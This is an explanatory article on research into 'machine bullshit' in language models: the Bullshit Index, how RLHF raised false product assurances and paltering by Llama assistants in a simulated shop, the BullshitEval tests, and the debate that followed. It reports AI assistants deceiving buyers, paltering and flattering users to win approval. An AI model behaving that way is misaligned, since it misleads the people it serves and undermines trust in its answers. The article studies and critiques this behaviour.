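- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "may help improve results in some cases".
- Unverified claims present something as fact without evidence.

### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference itself, the team compared what a model appears to believe with what it claims. The belief p is the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it directly. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The Bullshit Index is one minus the absolute correlation between the two:

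BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (m₁ − m₀) × √(q(1 − q)) / σ

Here m₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, m₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, q is the share it claims are true, and σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.354. If it claims true, true, false, false, its average belief is 0.85 for the statements it calls true (m₁) and 0.15 for those it calls false (m₀). Then r = 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.354 = 0.99, and the index is 0.01. If it claims true, false, false, true, both averages are 0.5, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it claims false, false, true, true, r is −0.99 but the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do. The team therefore checks the sign of r to tell honesty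 from lying.

The index is undefined for a model that always says "true", since m₀ is then an average over no cases. This is awkward, because an assistant that tells every buyer that every product is suitable is an obvious case of bullshit.

The index can also rise when a model becomes more likely to answer "true". Suppose a model gives ten statements probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It scores 0.13 if it claims that only the five most likely are true, but 0.48 if it claims that all but the least likely are true, even though its beliefs determine every claim in both cases. In the second case the model overclaims badly, but it isn't indifferent in the sense the index is meant to capture. The index also can't detect paltering, since a model that misleads people with true statements it believes gets a low score.

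### What changed after RLHF

The main experiment used Marketplace, the simulated shop from *RLHS*. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the team took the cheapest product and made three versions of the product list. In one the product had the feature the buyer needed, in another it lacked it, and in another the list didn't specify. The cheapest product is the one a buyer would most like to hear is suitable. A strong language model then classified what the assistant had told the buyer. These are the shares of replies in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

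| What the product list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The rate at which Llama-2-7B claimed a feature rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was not specified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. The list still had some effect, since the assistants claimed a feature less often when it was missing. But the statistical association between the facts and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

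The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 on the original Marketplace scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.216 to 0.355, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The paper doesn't state which of the two models the scores belong to. Part of the increase may come from the assistant saying "yes" more readily. The false assurances in the table are better evidence of harm because the claims were compared directly with the product list.

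Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. They found that after RLHF the assistants made many more claims about features they rated as unlikely. This fits their explanation, but their measure of belief was crude. They asked the model whether a product had the feature, allowed only "yes" or "no", and took the probability of the first token as the belief. When the list doesn't specify a feature, the right answer is that there is no way to tell, but the model could not give that answer. The team acknowledged that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

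They also claimed that RLHF increases deception more when the truth is unknown than when the feature is known to be absent, but this finding isn't robust because it depends on the measure. The odds of a false assurance (the share of replies that gave one divided by the share that didn't) grew about 21-fold when the feature was unknown and 16-fold when it was absent, a difference that was significant in the team's test. But the share of replies that gave a false assurance grew less when the feature was unknown (4.0-fold) than when it was absent (5.8-fold). The two measures disagree in the same way for Llama-2-7B. False assurances were more common when the truth was unknown, both before and after training.

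### Why paltering mattered most

All four forms became more common in the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. These increases seem to be in percentage points.

In one example, a buyer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two models had one, at $363 and $302. A third cost $268, but the list didn't specify its filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 model. Afterwards it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement", praised it for being bagless and easy to empty, and never mentioned that its filter type was unknown. The team classified this answer as paltering, but the categories overlap a good deal. The answer also uses a weasel word, "may", and says the product is popular with customers, which nothing in the list supports.

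The team used a regression to estimate how the buyer's true utility, the score from *RLHS*, changed when a reply contained one form of bullshit and the others stayed fixed.

| Form | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

After RLHF, paltering was associated with a loss of nearly one point, the difference between buying nothing and buying the wrong product. Paltering became more common and more harmful, while empty rhetoric caused no measurable harm. But a regression can't fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of circumstances. An assistant has more to leave out when a product is unsuitable, and buying an unsuitable product lowers the score whatever the assistant says.

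### Tests on other models

The team also wrote BullshitEval, a test with 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. Each role comes with four versions of the facts and six kinds of question, which makes 2,400 scenarios. The team used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each reply contained any of the four forms of bullshit. RLHF increased each form in Llama-3-8B's replies by roughly 8 to 10 points on this test and by 4 to 10 on a set of political questions. The effect of the shopping training thus carried over to other subjects, but it was much weaker there.

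The other experiments changed the prompt and used models mostly from 2024. These were the open models Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, along with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini. All are now well behind the leading models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before it answers, increased empty rhetoric and paltering. The increases for GPT-4o-mini are 20.9 and 11.5 points in the paper's text, but 21.9 and 14.5 in its chart. Most of the models used fewer weasel words when they reasoned first.

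Another prompt created a conflict of interest by telling the assistant to serve both the user and a company. All four forms became more common, and unverified claims rose by about 26 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the ordinary prompts already contained a milder conflict, since they told the assistant to sell or pitch something. The rates on BullshitEval therefore partly measure how well a model follows instructions to sell.

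In the political test, weasel words were the most common form of machine bullshit, appearing in 36% to 83% of replies to questions about political opinions, depending on the model. This result is hard to interpret because the judge was instructed to count words like "some" and "might", which a careful writer also uses when the evidence is mixed or people disagree. Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the question raised Llama 3.3's paltering from 0% to 19%.

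The team also calculated index scores close to the maximum on BullshitEval, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores are weak evidence of indifference, because the calculation covered only scenarios with a real drawback, and a claim counted as "true" if the assistant disclosed the drawback. A perfectly honest assistant would disclose every drawback, so its index would be undefined. Its beliefs might also vary too little to correlate with anything, since every drawback was real. The table of results probably also contains a misprint. It lists a correlation of −0.48 beside the index of 0.952, but that correlation would give an index of 0.52. If its decimal point moves one place to the left, all six entries fit the formula.

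### Can people recognise it?

The counts of the four forms depend on the AI judge, so the team checked it against 1,200 people. Ten people assessed each of 30 replies for each form. They barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, with paltering at 0.11. One likely reason is that participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply, and it is hard to spot a misleading omission without knowing what the assistant left out.

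The judge matched the raters' majority view in 90% of cases for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words and 70% for the other two forms. Where at least 80% of the raters agreed, it matched them every time, but those were presumably the easiest cases. In another study, 300 people first read the judge's reasoning and then agreed with it 89% to 96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that reading the reasoning had probably influenced the participants.

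Random mistakes by the judge are more likely to hide a difference between two models than to create one, so the large increases in the shop are probably real. The smaller differences elsewhere are less certain.

These results also aren't independent support for *RLHS*. The team reused the two models from that study, trained on the same simulated shoppers' preferences, and tested them mainly in the same shop. Anything unusual about that training would affect both papers. The team recommends hindsight simulation as a remedy on the *Machine Bullshit* website, but the experiments compare models only before and after RLHF, so they don't show whether hindsight simulation lowers the index.

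### Can a chatbot be indifferent to the truth?

Some critics think the description is a mistake, because a chatbot has no beliefs to disregard and no intentions to hide. Before Liang's team, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater had applied Frankfurt's idea to AI in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They distinguished "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's aims. When the linguistics blog Language Log discussed their article in a post of the same name, one reader replied that language models, unlike bullshitters, have no motives. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* likewise objects that the concept doesn't fit a system without agency. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who build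 and use them.

Liang and his co-authors answer by replacing belief and intent with two terms that do not require consciousness. A model's "effective belief" is how it internally represents reality, and its "effective intent" is the outcome it prioritises. An assistant trained to maximise satisfaction therefore has satisfaction as its effective intent. The reply is reasonable if these terms help to predict what a model does, but it makes the argument depend on how well the team measured effective belief and intent. The index tests only for indifference to the truth, not for a hidden aim, so on its own it supports the charge of soft bullshit but not the stronger one.

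Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether talk of beliefs is useful in this way. They took 500 cases from each of three areas (medicine, the party game Werewolf and social science) and asked models 16 different questions about each case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then estimated the model's degree of belief about each case as a single number and checked whether it predicted answers they had held back. It predicted them well for the most capable models but much less well for weaker ones. This favours Liang's general approach but is less encouraging for his main experiment, which used two small models and inferred each belief from a single question.

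Another option is to leave out beliefs and define bullshit in language models entirely by their output, as *Output first* (2026), a talk on the same debate, does. The team's four forms already come close to this, since the judge looks for them in the text, although the instructions for paltering still mention intention.

### Later research and press coverage

Other groups have since found related problems by different methods. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by its effect on the listener. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and after each turn a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about it. The further those beliefs are from the facts, the higher the deception score. This measure can detect paltering, which the Bullshit Index can't.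 Models deceived in about 26% of turns even when their instructions seemed harmless, and models trained with RLHF did so at an average rate of 43%. That average shows that RLHF doesn't prevent deception, but it isn't enough to show that RLHF causes it. Further training with a penalty for deception reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models.

Wu et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, also compared models' beliefs with their output, testing 16 leading models without prompts that encourage lying. In most of the models, beliefs and output became less consistent as tasks got harder, and more capable models were not always more honest. The problem is therefore not limited to small models acting as shop assistants.

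*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) helps explain mathematically when training on approval would cause machine bullshit. It shows that preference training makes a model agree with users more if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree earn a higher average reward than the rest. Biased human preferences can create this gap, which a penalty for agreement can cancel. By the same reasoning, false assurances should become more common in Liang's shop experiment whenever they earn better ratings than honest answers, and rarer when buyers learn the outcome before rating.

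Some writers have drawn broader conclusions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF inherently makes models indifferent to truth because truth plays no part in the reward. This is too strong, since Liang's work on hindsight shows that evaluators can reward accuracy when they know how the advice turned out. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) cites the Bullshit Index in arguing that labelling text as AI-made does little good on its own.

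Some accounts outside research stated the results too broadly. The OECD's AI-generated incident summary, *AI Chatbots Prioritize User Satisfaction Over Truth, Leading to Systematic Misinformation* (2025), applied the findings on RLHF to ChatGPT and Gemini. The team had tested earlier models from both families, but had compared only the two small Llama models before and after RLHF. "The AI Bullsh**t Index And The Psychology Behind It", in the advertising trade publication MediaPost, got the index itself wrong. It described a high score as a sign of confident-sounding statements with some certainty or reliability, but a high score means that a model's claims have little to do with its beliefs.

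### Liang's public statements

Liang writes on his home page that his long-term goal is to build safe, reliable AI systems that help people effectively. In *Machine Bullshit*, he and his co-authors warn that misleading language could have serious social consequences as language models spread into education, healthcare and public policy. They want developers to make truthfulness a core aim of training and deployment, and hope their work will inform public debate. The paper proposes ways to measure the problem but no laws or rules for companies.

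He was also among the organisers of a workshop called Public Trust in Autonomous Systems. The International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) accepted the proposal in December 2024, and the organisers planned to hold the workshop in May 2025, two months before *Machine Bullshit* appeared.
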